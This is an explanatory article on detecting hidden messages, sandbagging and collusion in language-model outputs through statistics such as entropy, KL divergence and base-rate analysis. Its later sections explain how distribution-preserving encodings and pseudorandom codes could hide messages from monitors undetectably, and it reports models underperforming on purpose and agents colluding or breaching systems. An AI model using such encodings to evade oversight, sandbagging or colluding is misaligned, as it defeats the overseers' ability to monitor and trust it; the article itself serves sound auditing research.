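# Statistical Anomalies in AI Model Outputs as Evidence of Hidden Behavior

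## Hidden messages, sandbagging and collusion, and the output statistics used to look for them

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, assigning probabilities to the candidates for each piece and picking one. A large enough sample of its output therefore has measurable regularities, such as how often a word occurs, how predictable the sentences are, how lists and line breaks are formatted, and which letters the model picks on multiple-choice tests. A statistical anomaly is a departure from those regularities. Auditors look for anomalies because they may reveal behavior that isn't visible in any single reply, such as a message hidden in ordinary prose, a test failed on purpose, or two models secretly working together. The main difficulty is that a software update or a changed setting can also change these statistics.

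### From probabilities to text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example that continues "So long and thanks for", using a vocabulary of only four tokens. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

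A sampler then draws one token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the draw works like a lookup. The probabilities divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stretches, the computer generates a pseudo-random number, and the stretch containing that number determines the token. Here a number below 0.44 gives "all", one from 0.44 to 0.77 gives "the", one from 0.77 to 0.92 gives "your", and anything higher gives "that". The program appends the token to the text and the model computes a new distribution for the next step, so one different draw early on can change the rest of a reply.

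Temperature is a number $T$ that divides the scores before softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. At $T=1$ nothing changes. At $T=0.5$ the four probabilities become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02, and at $T=0.1$ "all" alone takes 0.95. At $T=10$ they are almost level, between 0.27 and 0.23. Operators often trim the distribution as well. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales them, so with $k=2$ the example shrinks to "all" at 0.57 and "the" at 0.43.

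### Surprisal, entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

Surprisal measures how unexpected one token was. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that appeared:

$$s(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. "All" has a surprisal of 1.18 bits, "the" 1.60, "your" 2.74 and "that" 3.64.

Entropy is the average surprisal to expect before the draw:

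$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The entropy for the four tokens is 1.75 bits. It would be 2 bits, the maximum, if all four were equally likely, and zero if one were certain. Entropy describes the whole distribution, while surprisal describes the single token sampled from it.

Perplexity applies to a stretch of text. It is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i)}$$

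Suppose, for simplicity, that the same four choices came up at every step and the sampler produced "all", "the", "all", "that". The average surprisal is 1.90 bits and the perplexity is 3.74, so the text is about as unpredictable as a series of choices among 3.74 equally likely tokens. Natural logarithms with powers of $e$ give the same perplexity. The model that scores a text may not be the one that wrote it, so a perplexity means little unless the reader knows which model did the scoring. Jurafsky and Martin add that perplexities from two models are hard to compare if the models split text into tokens differently.

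KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is never negative, as the university lecture slides *Statistical methods in NLP* show, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It generally differs from $D(Q\,\|\,P)$, and it is infinite if $P$ allows a token that $Q$ rules out. The four measures are related, since text drawn from $P$ but scored under $Q$ has an average surprisal of $H(P) + D(P\,\|\,Q)$.

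A crude way to hide a message in these choices is to write "all" for a 0 and "the" for a 1, and never use the other two tokens. If zeros and ones are equally common, "all" and "the" each appear half the time. The table compares this encoder with some alternatives, with each scored under the ordinary distribution at temperature 1.

| How the tokens arise | all / the / your / that | Entropy (bits) | Average surprisal (bits) | Perplexity | KL divergence from ordinary (bits) |
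|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.44 / 0.33 / 0.15 / 0.08 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.59 / 0.32 / 0.07 / 0.02 | 1.36 | 1.48 | 2.78 | 0.12 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.57 / 0.43 / 0 / 0 | 0.99 | 1.36 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Crude encoder | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 2.62 | 0.39 |
| "All" and "the" swapped | 0.33 / 0.44 / 0.15 / 0.08 | 1.75 | 1.80 | 3.47 | 0.05 |

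The encoder's text is *less* surprising than ordinary text, so an auditor who watches only for high perplexity would miss it. The swapped distribution has exactly the same entropy as the original, even though half its entries have changed. The encoder also looks almost the same as top-k sampling, a routine setting.

KL divergence quantifies that last problem, because it is the average evidence each token supplies for $P$ over $Q$. Ten bits of evidence make a text about a thousand times more probable under one explanation than under the other. At 0.39 bits a token, an auditor comparing the encoder with ordinary sampling needs about 26 tokens on average to reach ten bits. The encoder's divergence from top-k sampling is only 0.015 bits a token, so separating those two takes about 670 tokens. After 26 tokens, an auditor who never considers top-k sampling would have very strong evidence for the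 encoder over ordinary sampling, but could easily be wrong to conclude that the text came from the encoder.

### Three covert behaviors

A hidden encoding, traditionally called steganography, is a message carried by ordinary-looking text and readable only by someone who knows the scheme. Unlike cryptography, which makes a message unreadable but leaves it in plain view, steganography conceals that there is a message. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) illustrates the difference with a barrel of magic potion smuggled among barrels of wine. The text that the model would have produced with no message in it is called the cover text. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) describe a model that has picked up confidential investment information in training and passes it to a user inside innocuous replies, while a monitor reads every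 word.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) notes that language models have made text with hidden messages much more fluent, so awkward prose is no longer a reliable sign of one. An encoding might still affect token choice, as in the table above, or formatting. For example, a model could encode one bit per list by starting the items with either hyphens or asterisks, and few readers would notice.

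Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test of capability. For instance, a model that can answer hard virology questions might give wrong answers when the score will decide what safeguards it needs. A low score alone cannot show sandbagging, because a model that lacks the knowledge also scores low, so the pattern of answers has to be examined too. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on questions with ten options, A to J. One of them, Llama-3-8B, shifted towards the middle options, answering E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. The entropy of its answer letters, as a share of the maximum, fell from 0.977 to 0.793. But a lopsided pattern is suspicious only if it differs from the same model's pattern under honest instructions, which can also be uneven. Phi-3.5-mini, another of the three, answered J 18.8% of the time when told to answer honestly,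 where an even spread would give 10%.

Collusion is covert coordination between models or agents against the interest of those they work for. An agent here is a model that takes actions, such as placing bids or sending messages. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) gives the example of rigged procurement, in which several suppliers' agents steer an auction even though every bid is well formed and no single transcript is incriminating. Such collusion can show up as statistical dependence between the agents. Suppose two agents each bid low in half of all auctions. If they act independently, both bid low in a quarter of the auctions. If they take turns, they never both bid low. Each agent's own record looks the same in either case, so the difference appears only in their joint record. Mutual information, which is the KL divergence between the joint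 distribution and the one that independence would produce, is zero bits in the first case and one bit in the second. Dependence does not prove collusion, however, because the bids of two honest agents that read the same steel price will also move together.

Definitions of collusion differ on whether agents must communicate, which matters for testing. Some require only harm. In *Colosseum* (2026), for example, colluding agents form a coalition that pursues secondary goals and degrades the joint objective. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) also requires that the agents communicate, explicitly or implicitly. If agents arrive at high prices without communicating, their bids may be statistically dependent, but their text will contain no hidden message to detect.

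Hidden encodings and collusion can also occur together, which Motwani and colleagues call secret collusion. They give a reason to expect it even without assuming that agents intend to deceive. If agents reach their main goal better by colluding, and only detected collusion is penalized, then secret collusion scores higher than both honest work and open collusion. Training that rewards the score would push agents towards it.

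### The warden's problem

The standard model for this kind of monitoring is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters on condition that he can read everything, and he expects them to try to hide something. The prisoners have to conceal the plan in letters that look innocent, while the warden tries to tell from the letters whether they contain a hidden message.

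The idea grew out of treaty verification. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes equipment for monitoring a nuclear test ban. The equipment sends encrypted messages, which the host country can decrypt to confirm that they contain only what the parties agreed. Simmons's simplest way of cheating uses two secret encryption keys. A message encrypted with either key decrypts to the same text, so the host always finds what it expected. The receiver, who knows both keys, learns one extra bit by working out which one the sender used. The hidden information is in the choice between two equivalent forms, and a language model has a choice of that sort at nearly every token.

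The classical way to detect hidden messages is to compare a suspect message with a known distribution of innocent ones. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that this is circular for the reasoning that models write out before they answer, because collecting innocent examples requires already knowing which examples are innocent. They point to strange wording in the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, which might be a harmless oddity or an attempt at encoding. They argue that looking for abnormal text fails because hidden content can look entirely normal and odd text can come from quirks of training. Oddities can also mislead investigators looking for sandbagging. In an exercise reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), harmless models with planted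 quirks, such as frequent double negatives, looked to investigators as if they were sandbagging.

Each of these tests has to distinguish covert behavior from harmless causes of the same anomaly. How well it can do so depends partly on how rare covert behavior is and partly on what the auditor can see.

### What the auditor has to work with

Access is usually labelled black-box, grey-box or white-box, but authors disagree about what grey-box means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count an evaluator who sees token probabilities as having grey-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box means having a deployed system's records, such as logs, prompts and tool calls, but not the model's internals. It is therefore safer to ask what the auditor has access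 to than to rely on the label.

| The auditor has | What the auditor can compute |
|---|---|
| Text only | Frequencies of tokens, answers and formatting; dependence between agents' messages; perplexity under some other model |
| Token probabilities recorded with the text | Surprisal under the model that wrote it; entropy at each step, if the record covers the whole distribution and not just the top few tokens |
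| The right to query the model | Fresh output from the same or altered prompts, and so a baseline for comparison |
| The weights | All of the above under any chosen setting, plus the model's internal activations |

These kinds of access can't be strictly ranked, because an investigator may have complete logs but no way to rerun the model, while an ordinary customer can query a model repeatedly without ever seeing a probability. Motwani and colleagues make a related distinction between a passive monitor, which only reads the agents' messages, and an active one, which can also insert its own.

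Third parties can often only send prompts and read replies, and their access depends on the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Access may remain limited even after a serious incident. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation, but they could not query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

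But deeper access to a model does not always make its lies easier to detect. Goyal and colleagues trained small detectors to spot lies by four language models, varying the detector's size, the number of queries it had and how much of each model it could see. Seeing one layer of the model's internal activations made the crucial difference, and further layers added little. On kinds of lie absent from the training data, more access did not always help, but a larger detector still did.

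## How much an alarm proves: error rates and base rates

Whatever access an auditor has, a statistical test usually gives each transcript a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of covert transcripts that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. The base rate is the share of all examined transcripts that are covert. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. It measures how many times more probable an alarm is for a covert transcript than for a harmless one.

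### From an alarm to a probability

Call the base rate $b$, the detection rate $d$ and the false-alarm rate $f$. A share $bd$ of all transcripts is both covert and flagged, and a share $(1-b)f$ is harmless but flagged anyway. The probability that a flagged transcript is covert is therefore

$$P(\text{covert}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

This is Bayes' theorem. It is often easier to use with odds:

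$$\text{odds after the alarm} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

So an alarm multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and where the odds end up depends on where they started.

Suppose an auditor tests one million transcripts, of which 100, or one in 10,000, are covert. The test flags 99% of covert transcripts and 1% of harmless ones. It flags 99 covert transcripts and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the 10,098 alarms are correct. An alarm raises the probability that a transcript is covert from 0.01% to about 1%, but if the auditor concluded that every flagged transcript was covert, they would be wrong about 99% of the time.

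The table shows what happens to the same million transcripts when the error rates change.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right, 99% detection | Share that are right, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% | 83% |

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate has to be about one in 10,000, the same as the base rate. The detection rate matters much less. If a test misses half the covert transcripts but has a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, its alarms are far more likely to be right than those from a test that misses almost none but has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The base rate matters just as much as the false-alarm rate. If one transcript in 100 were covert, half the alarms from the original test would be right, and if half the transcripts were covert, 99%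 of the alarms would be right.

### Axelsson and the security officer

People tend to judge an alarm by the test's accuracy and forget the base rate, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked out its consequences for software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. The paper's introductory example is a medical test, with the same figures as the example above. The test is 99% accurate, one person in 10,000 has the disease, and a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

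The main scenario is a small installation with a few tens of workstations and one security officer. It produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of alarms are right if detection is perfect, and about 58% are right at a more realistic detection rate of 70%. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are right even with perfect detection. An officer who reviews records in groups of ten would then get 100 false alarms a day while looking for two intrusions.

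Axelsson expected an officer in that position to start ignoring the alarms. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

Axelsson then compared the requirement with published tests of real detectors. Signature detectors, which match known attack patterns, sometimes came close to meeting it, though their detection rates fell sharply on previously unseen attacks. Anomaly detectors, which flag activity that is unusual for a user or machine, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The results for anomaly detectors are more relevant here, because an auditor who looks for unusual entropy or formatting in a model's output is doing anomaly detection.

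The calculation rests on assumed numbers, as Axelsson acknowledged. It also treats each event separately. An intruder who uses a stolen account may leave traces in many records, and software that pools those traces has more evidence than a single event provides.

### Searching three million images for hidden messages

In 2001, US newspapers reported that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on public websites. The articles gave no evidence, so Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, looked for the messages.

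A JPEG file stores a picture as a list of whole numbers. The programs commonly used to hide messages in JPEGs overwrote the last binary digit of many of these numbers with pieces of the message. Encrypted messages have about as many ones as zeros, so overwriting evens out the counts of values that differ only in that digit. If a picture contained many more 2s than 3s, the two counts would move closer together. Provos and Honeyman's program Stegdetect tests how closely the counts fit this evened-out pattern.

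They calibrated it on about 1,500 photographs from a digital camera and got no false alarms. It missed about 2% of messages hidden with a program called JSteg, between 15% and 60% with JPHide, and around 60% with an early version of OutGuess. They then ran it on two million images linked to eBay auctions. It flagged about 17,000, some 15,000 of them for JPHide. (They also give the share as over 1%, which is a little more than 17,000 in two million.)

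A flag showed only that a hidden message was likely, so Provos and Honeyman needed a way to confirm one. All three hiding programs could use a password, and a second program, Stegbreak, tried to guess it from a dictionary. Sixty computers made about 200,000 guesses a second and worked through all 15,000 JPHide images. Provos and Honeyman had planted images with known messages in every batch, and Stegbreak opened those but found no other hidden messages.

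They next searched Usenet, a network of discussion groups. Provos (2001), in *Stegdetect 0.4 released and results from USENET search available*, reported that about 20,000 of one million images were suspicious. Trying 1.8 million words and phrases as passwords again revealed no hidden messages.

The tools did work on a real message from someone else. ABC News had broadcast a demonstration image that supposedly contained a hidden picture. *Hidden image extracted from ABC News report* (McCullagh, 2001) says that Stegdetect flagged the image and Stegbreak found the password, "abc", in one second. The hidden picture was an aerial view of a military airport.

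The program raised no false alarms on the 1,500 camera photographs used for calibration but thousands on eBay because the eBay images were different. Many were of low quality, and Provos and Honeyman found that drawings and pictures with flat backgrounds could fool the test. Bad luck can't explain the discrepancy. If the true false-alarm rate on camera photographs had been 1%, the chance of seeing none in 1,500 would have been about one in 3.5 million. The rate they measured on camera photographs didn't apply to the images on eBay.

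The failure to open any image does not rule out hidden messages, because a dictionary finds only weak passwords, but it does limit how many there could have been. Provos and Honeyman cite a study in which nearly 25% of passwords were vulnerable to such guessing. If the same held for people hiding messages, and eleven of the 15,000 images held real messages, the chance of opening none would have been only about 4%. On that assumption, probably fewer than one JPHide alarm in 1,000 was right. Provos and Honeyman concluded that the most likely explanation was that hardly anyone was using steganography on the Internet.

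### Base rates in tests of AI systems

Nobody knows the base rate of covert behavior in AI transcripts, and published tests often use a convenient one. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agent behavior. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share.

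They then tested their own detectors. One had an AUROC of 0.879, so it scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session about 88% of the time. At its chosen threshold, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions, a likelihood ratio of only 4. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of its alarms would be right, with about 12 false alarms for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alarms would be right. This problem can't be seen from the AUROC, which does not depend on the base rate.

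A false-alarm rate also means little without a description of the harmless sessions used to measure it. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of a more difficult set. When 2% of sessions were attacks, the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary to 3.9% if all were difficult.

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) found a similar problem when it tested whether language models could spot hidden intentions in replies, such as covert advertising or political steering. Half the replies in the test set were manipulative. When the prompt named the kind of manipulation to look for, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 flagged 10% of harmless replies and missed 12% of manipulative ones. At those rates, about 90% of alarms would be correct if half of all replies were manipulative, 32% if one in 20 were, and 0.9% if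 one in 1,000 were.

An auditor often won't know what kind of manipulation to look for. When the prompt did not name one, GPT-4.1 flagged 19% of harmless replies and missed 20% of manipulative ones, which lowered the likelihood ratio from 8.8 to 4.2. GPT-5.4 missed 27% of manipulative replies but flagged only 10% of harmless ones, for a likelihood ratio of 7.3. If manipulation is rare, an alarm from GPT-5.4 is therefore stronger evidence of it than one from GPT-4.1, although Srivastav and colleagues argue from the higher miss rate that the more capable model did not help.

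Some newer tests adjust for rarity. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's misbehavior, reports what share of alarms would be correct at a base rate of 8%. This is an estimate of how often users send malicious requests, used as the closest available substitute for how often models misbehave. Since the true rate of misbehavior is unknown, it seems better to publish the detection and false-alarm rates and show the share of correct alarms at several base rates.

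### P-values and repeated tests

Auditors often report a p-value, which is the probability, under a specified model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here that model is usually the baseline, the distribution of the test statistic over harmless outputs. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn in the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Statistical Significance and P-Values* that a p-value is neither the probability that a hypothesis is true nor the probability that chance alone produced the data.

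In the example of the million transcripts, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate flags every transcript with a p-value of 0.01 or less. Because 99% of the flagged transcripts are innocent, it would be a large mistake to read that threshold as a 1% probability of innocence.

A tiny p-value also doesn't imply a large difference. Suppose a model normally starts half its lists with hyphens, and the share is 50.5% in a new sample of one million lists. If the lists are independent, the difference is ten standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance. But it is only half a percentage point, and a small software update could have caused it.

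Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 95% chance of raising no alarm on harmless output. The chance that twenty such tests all raise no alarm, if they are independent, is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Twenty tests could be twenty statistics computed on one transcript, or one statistic checked on fresh output every day for twenty days. An auditor who reports only the test that raised an alarm makes a chance result look like a discovery. Wasserstein and Lazar therefore ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed.

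The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Twenty tests at 0.25% each have at most a 5% chance of producing any false alarm, even if the tests are related. The correction also lowers the detection rate. For a million transcripts, the same 5% limit requires a p-value below 0.00000005, which is hard to calculate reliably for text.

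### Neighboring tokens are not independent samples

One reason is that most simple formulas treat each token as separate evidence, like a fresh coin flip, but tokens depend on each other. For example, a word that has appeared once in a text is much more likely to appear again. *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* explains that such dependence leaves the average result unchanged but can alter the chance of an unusual one. Five independent flips of a fair coin all come up heads one time in 32, but if the last four flips always copied the first, all five would come up heads half the time.

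*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) gives an extreme case. Its watermark makes a model favor a secret "green" part of the vocabulary, and the detector counts green tokens. If a model has to repeat "goal" a hundred thousand times, its text is either all green or not green at all. When half the vocabulary is green, the all-green result happens half the time, but a formula that assumes independence would place it 316 standard deviations above average.

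Ordinary text is much less repetitive. A common correction replaces the number of tokens $n$ with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighboring values. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) measured this for token entropies in 18,705 texts from ten models. A typical correlation was 0.061, which makes 1,000 tokens worth about 890. In about 16% of the texts, however, the correlation was stronger than 0.3 in size. At a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 tokens are worth only 540. *MirrorMark* (2026) also found weak dependence between token scores, in 2,500 texts without a watermark.

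Weak dependence may be a serious problem at a strict threshold even if it is harmless at a lenient one. At two standard deviations, a correlation of 0.3 roughly triples the false-alarm rate, from 2.3% to 7.1%. At four standard deviations, it raises the rate about fiftyfold, from 0.003% to 0.17%. Ignoring dependence is therefore most harmful when looking for rare behavior, which requires strict thresholds.

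In *ByteMark* (2026), a watermark detector that counted every repeated passage as new evidence flagged 5.1% of human-written Chinese texts at a threshold that should have flagged 2.28%. Counting each distinct passage once avoids the excess. Average scores also vary more among short texts, so a threshold set at one length has a different false-alarm rate at another (*How Short Is Too Short?*, 2026). Under the usual bell-curve approximation, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts will flag about 23% of harmless 100-token ones.

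The safest approach is to treat each transcript as one sample. The auditor can run the test on many harmless transcripts of similar length and count how often it raises an alarm, without assuming anything about individual tokens. But confirming a false-alarm rate near one in 10,000 this way requires tens of thousands of harmless transcripts.

### A difference and its cause

A low p-value supports the claim that an output differs from the baseline if the calculation is sound. *Statistical laws in linguistics* (2015) points out that a low p-value may only reflect the false assumption that words are independent. Claiming that covert behavior caused the difference is a much stronger claim, and to support it the auditor also has to show that harmless causes are less likely than covert behavior to produce it.

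The false-alarm rate in Bayes' theorem has to include those harmless causes. Suppose a share $h$ of harmless transcripts has shifted for some ordinary reason, such as a new temperature setting. The test flags a share $g$ of these, and it flags a share $f_0$ of the rest by chance. The real false-alarm rate is then

$$f = (1-h)f_0 + hg$$

Suppose a stricter test on the same million transcripts flags only one harmless transcript in 10,000 by chance. About half its alarms should be right. But if 1% of harmless transcripts have shifted and the test flags half of those, there are about 5,100 false alarms instead of 100, and under 2% of alarms are right. Longer transcripts make this worse because they make harmless shifts easier to detect as well. The auditor needs a baseline that contains the harmless shifts, or a statistic that responds to the covert behavior but not to those shifts.

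Many of the eBay alarms probably had this cause. Drawings and low-quality pictures differed statistically from the camera photographs, so Stegdetect often detected a real anomaly, but one that hidden messages hadn't caused.

### One transcript or the whole model

A test can show that a model's output differs from the baseline without showing which transcripts are unusual. Suppose a test with a 1% false-alarm rate flags 200 of a model's 10,000 transcripts. Chance would produce about 100 flags, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the model's output almost certainly differs from the baseline. But a model that matched the baseline would have set off about half as many alarms, so the auditor can't tell which of the 200 flagged transcripts are the unusual ones.

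Rare hidden behavior can leave the total number of alarms almost unchanged. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a harmless model would set off about 10,000 alarms in a million transcripts. A model that hides a message in one transcript in 10,000 would set off about 10,098, but the count varies by about 100 through chance alone. Even with a much larger sample, the auditor would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, because a harmless model with a rate of 1.01% would produce about the same excess.

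One confirmed case proves that a behavior occurs, but not how often. Srivastav and colleagues gave publicly available models prompts designed to bring out ten kinds of hidden intention. For each kind, they tried five prompts on three models, and every model produced at least one example. They present this as evidence that the behaviors exist and don't estimate how common the behaviors are.

The base rate also depends on whether the auditor is judging a transcript or a model. For a transcript, it is the share of transcripts that contain covert behavior, and for a model, it is the share of comparable models that behave covertly. An auditor who tests 20 harmless models at a 5% false-alarm rate should expect to wrongly flag one of them.

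## When a hidden message must change the statistics of text

The examples so far assumed a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. For hidden messages, how good the two rates can be together is limited by how much the distribution of message-bearing text differs from that of cover text. If the two distributions are identical, no statistical test of the text can tell them apart. An auditor should therefore ask whether a hidden message would have to leave a statistical trace before starting to look for one.

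### Cachin's bound

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's problem as a choice between two explanations for a text. Either it comes from the distribution of cover text, $C$, or it comes from the distribution of message-bearing text, $S$. Cachin's warden knows both distributions and how the hiding scheme works, but does not have the secret key. With $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, as before, every test the warden could run satisfies

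$$d\log_2\frac{d}{f}+(1-d)\log_2\frac{1-d}{1-f}\;\le\;D(S\,\|\,C)$$

The left side is also a KL divergence. A test either raises an alarm or doesn't, and it raises one with probability $d$ on message-bearing text and $f$ on cover text. The left side measures how far apart the distributions $(d, 1-d)$ and $(f, 1-f)$ are.

The inequality holds because processing data can't increase KL divergence. A test sorts texts into two groups, which discards the differences between texts in the same group and creates no new ones. For example, the crude encoder that uses only "all" and "the" has a divergence of 0.39 bits per token from ordinary sampling. An auditor who records only whether each token is one of those two keeps 0.38 of the 0.39 bits, while one who records only whether each token is "all" keeps 0.01. The argument doesn't depend on what the test computes, so the bound also covers neural networks,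 human readers and future tests.

Cachin stated the inequality for the divergence in the other direction, $D(C\,\|\,S)$. The same argument proves both versions, and any test has to satisfy both. By Cachin's version, a warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner misses at least a fraction $2^{-D(C\|S)}$ of the hidden messages, which means at least half of them if the divergence is one bit.

If the divergence is zero, the detection rate must equal the false-alarm rate, so an alarm is no evidence of a message.

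### How much text a test needs

Suppose an encoding changes the text only slightly, so that $D(S\,\|\,C)$ is 0.001 bits per token. An auditor wants to detect 90% of messages with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The left side of the inequality is then

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.01}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.99}\approx 5.51\text{ bits}$$

If the tokens are independent, their divergences add up, so the text must contain at least about 5,500 tokens. For a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the left side rises to 17.47 bits and the minimum length rises to about 17,500 tokens.

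Real tests need more tokens than this. The best possible test adds up each token's log-likelihood ratio and compares the total with a threshold. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, it would need about 9,400 tokens for the first target and 26,000 for the second. Only an auditor who knows both distributions can run that test. A test based on perplexity alone might never succeed, because an encoding can change the distribution without changing the average surprisal.

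The sum also depends on what the 0.001 bits measure. They add up even when tokens depend on each other if they are the average divergence between next-token distributions, given all the text so far. A divergence between overall token frequencies adds up only when the tokens are independent. For example, an encoder could change which tokens follow which while leaving the frequency of every token unchanged. The divergence between token frequencies would then be zero, but an auditor who counted pairs of tokens could still detect the message.

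### Messages in place of random numbers

The crude encoder leaves a trace because it doesn't use the model's probabilities, but an encoder can use them. The sampler described earlier picks each token with a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. The text would have the same distribution if the numbers came from another source, as long as they were equally random.

A well-encrypted message looks like random digits to anyone without the key. If those digits take the place of the sampler's random numbers, "all" still appears 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time. The expected surprisal, perplexity, word frequencies and formatting all stay the same, because the text is an ordinary sample from the model. But someone with the key can recover the message from the word choices. An encoding that leaves the model's output distribution unchanged is called distribution-preserving.

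Encryption matters because without it the message's binary digits may not look random. If 60% of them were zeros, each digit would diverge from a random one by 0.029 bits. With one digit per token, once the text reached about 190 tokens, the bound would no longer rule out a test that detects 90% of hidden messages with a 1% false alarm rate.

Editing can also defeat the sender, since a few changed words could make the message unreadable. Senders usually handle this with an error-correcting code, which adds structure so that a damaged message can still be read, but auditors look for such structure. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, built codes whose structure is apparent only to someone with a decoding key. Any practical number of codewords looks random to any efficient observer without the key. The codewords can therefore replace the sampler's random numbers,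 and the receiver can still decode them after random substitutions in a fixed share of the text.

Christ and Gunn used these codes both for hidden messages and for watermarks, statistical marks that a provider puts in generated text and can detect with a secret key. Their proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, mainly learning parity with noise, which means working out a hidden string of bits from many sums of those bits when some of the sums are wrong.

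### Why predictable text leaves little room

A hidden message can only use the choices that the model leaves open, so a distribution-preserving encoding can carry, on average, no more bits per token than the entropy of the next-token distribution. In the four-token example at temperature 1, that limit is 1.75 bits, so a 100-bit message, or about a dozen characters, needs at least 57 tokens. At temperature 0.1, the entropy is only about 0.28 bits, and the same message needs about 360 tokens. If the model always picks the most probable token, any hidden message must change the reply, and anyone who can run the model will notice the change.

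A model's average entropy can misstate how much room a given reply has for a hidden message. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) describe a model that usually stops at once but occasionally writes a long random string. Suppose it stops at once 99 times in 100 and otherwise writes 10,000 random bits. Its average entropy is over 100 bits per reply, but 99% of its replies have no room for a watermark. Christ and colleagues therefore use the total surprisal of each reply, which they call its empirical entropy.

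They also proved that a watermark can be detected if it appears in replies with low total surprisal. A reply with a total surprisal of at most $t$ bits has a probability of at least $2^{-t}$, so there can be at most $2^t$ such replies to a prompt. For $t=10$, that is at most 1,024 replies, and an auditor can query the original and watermarked models often enough to compare how common each reply is. For $t=100$, there could be $10^{30}$ replies, far too many to compare this way. An auditor who can choose the prompts should therefore include some that have few possible answers.

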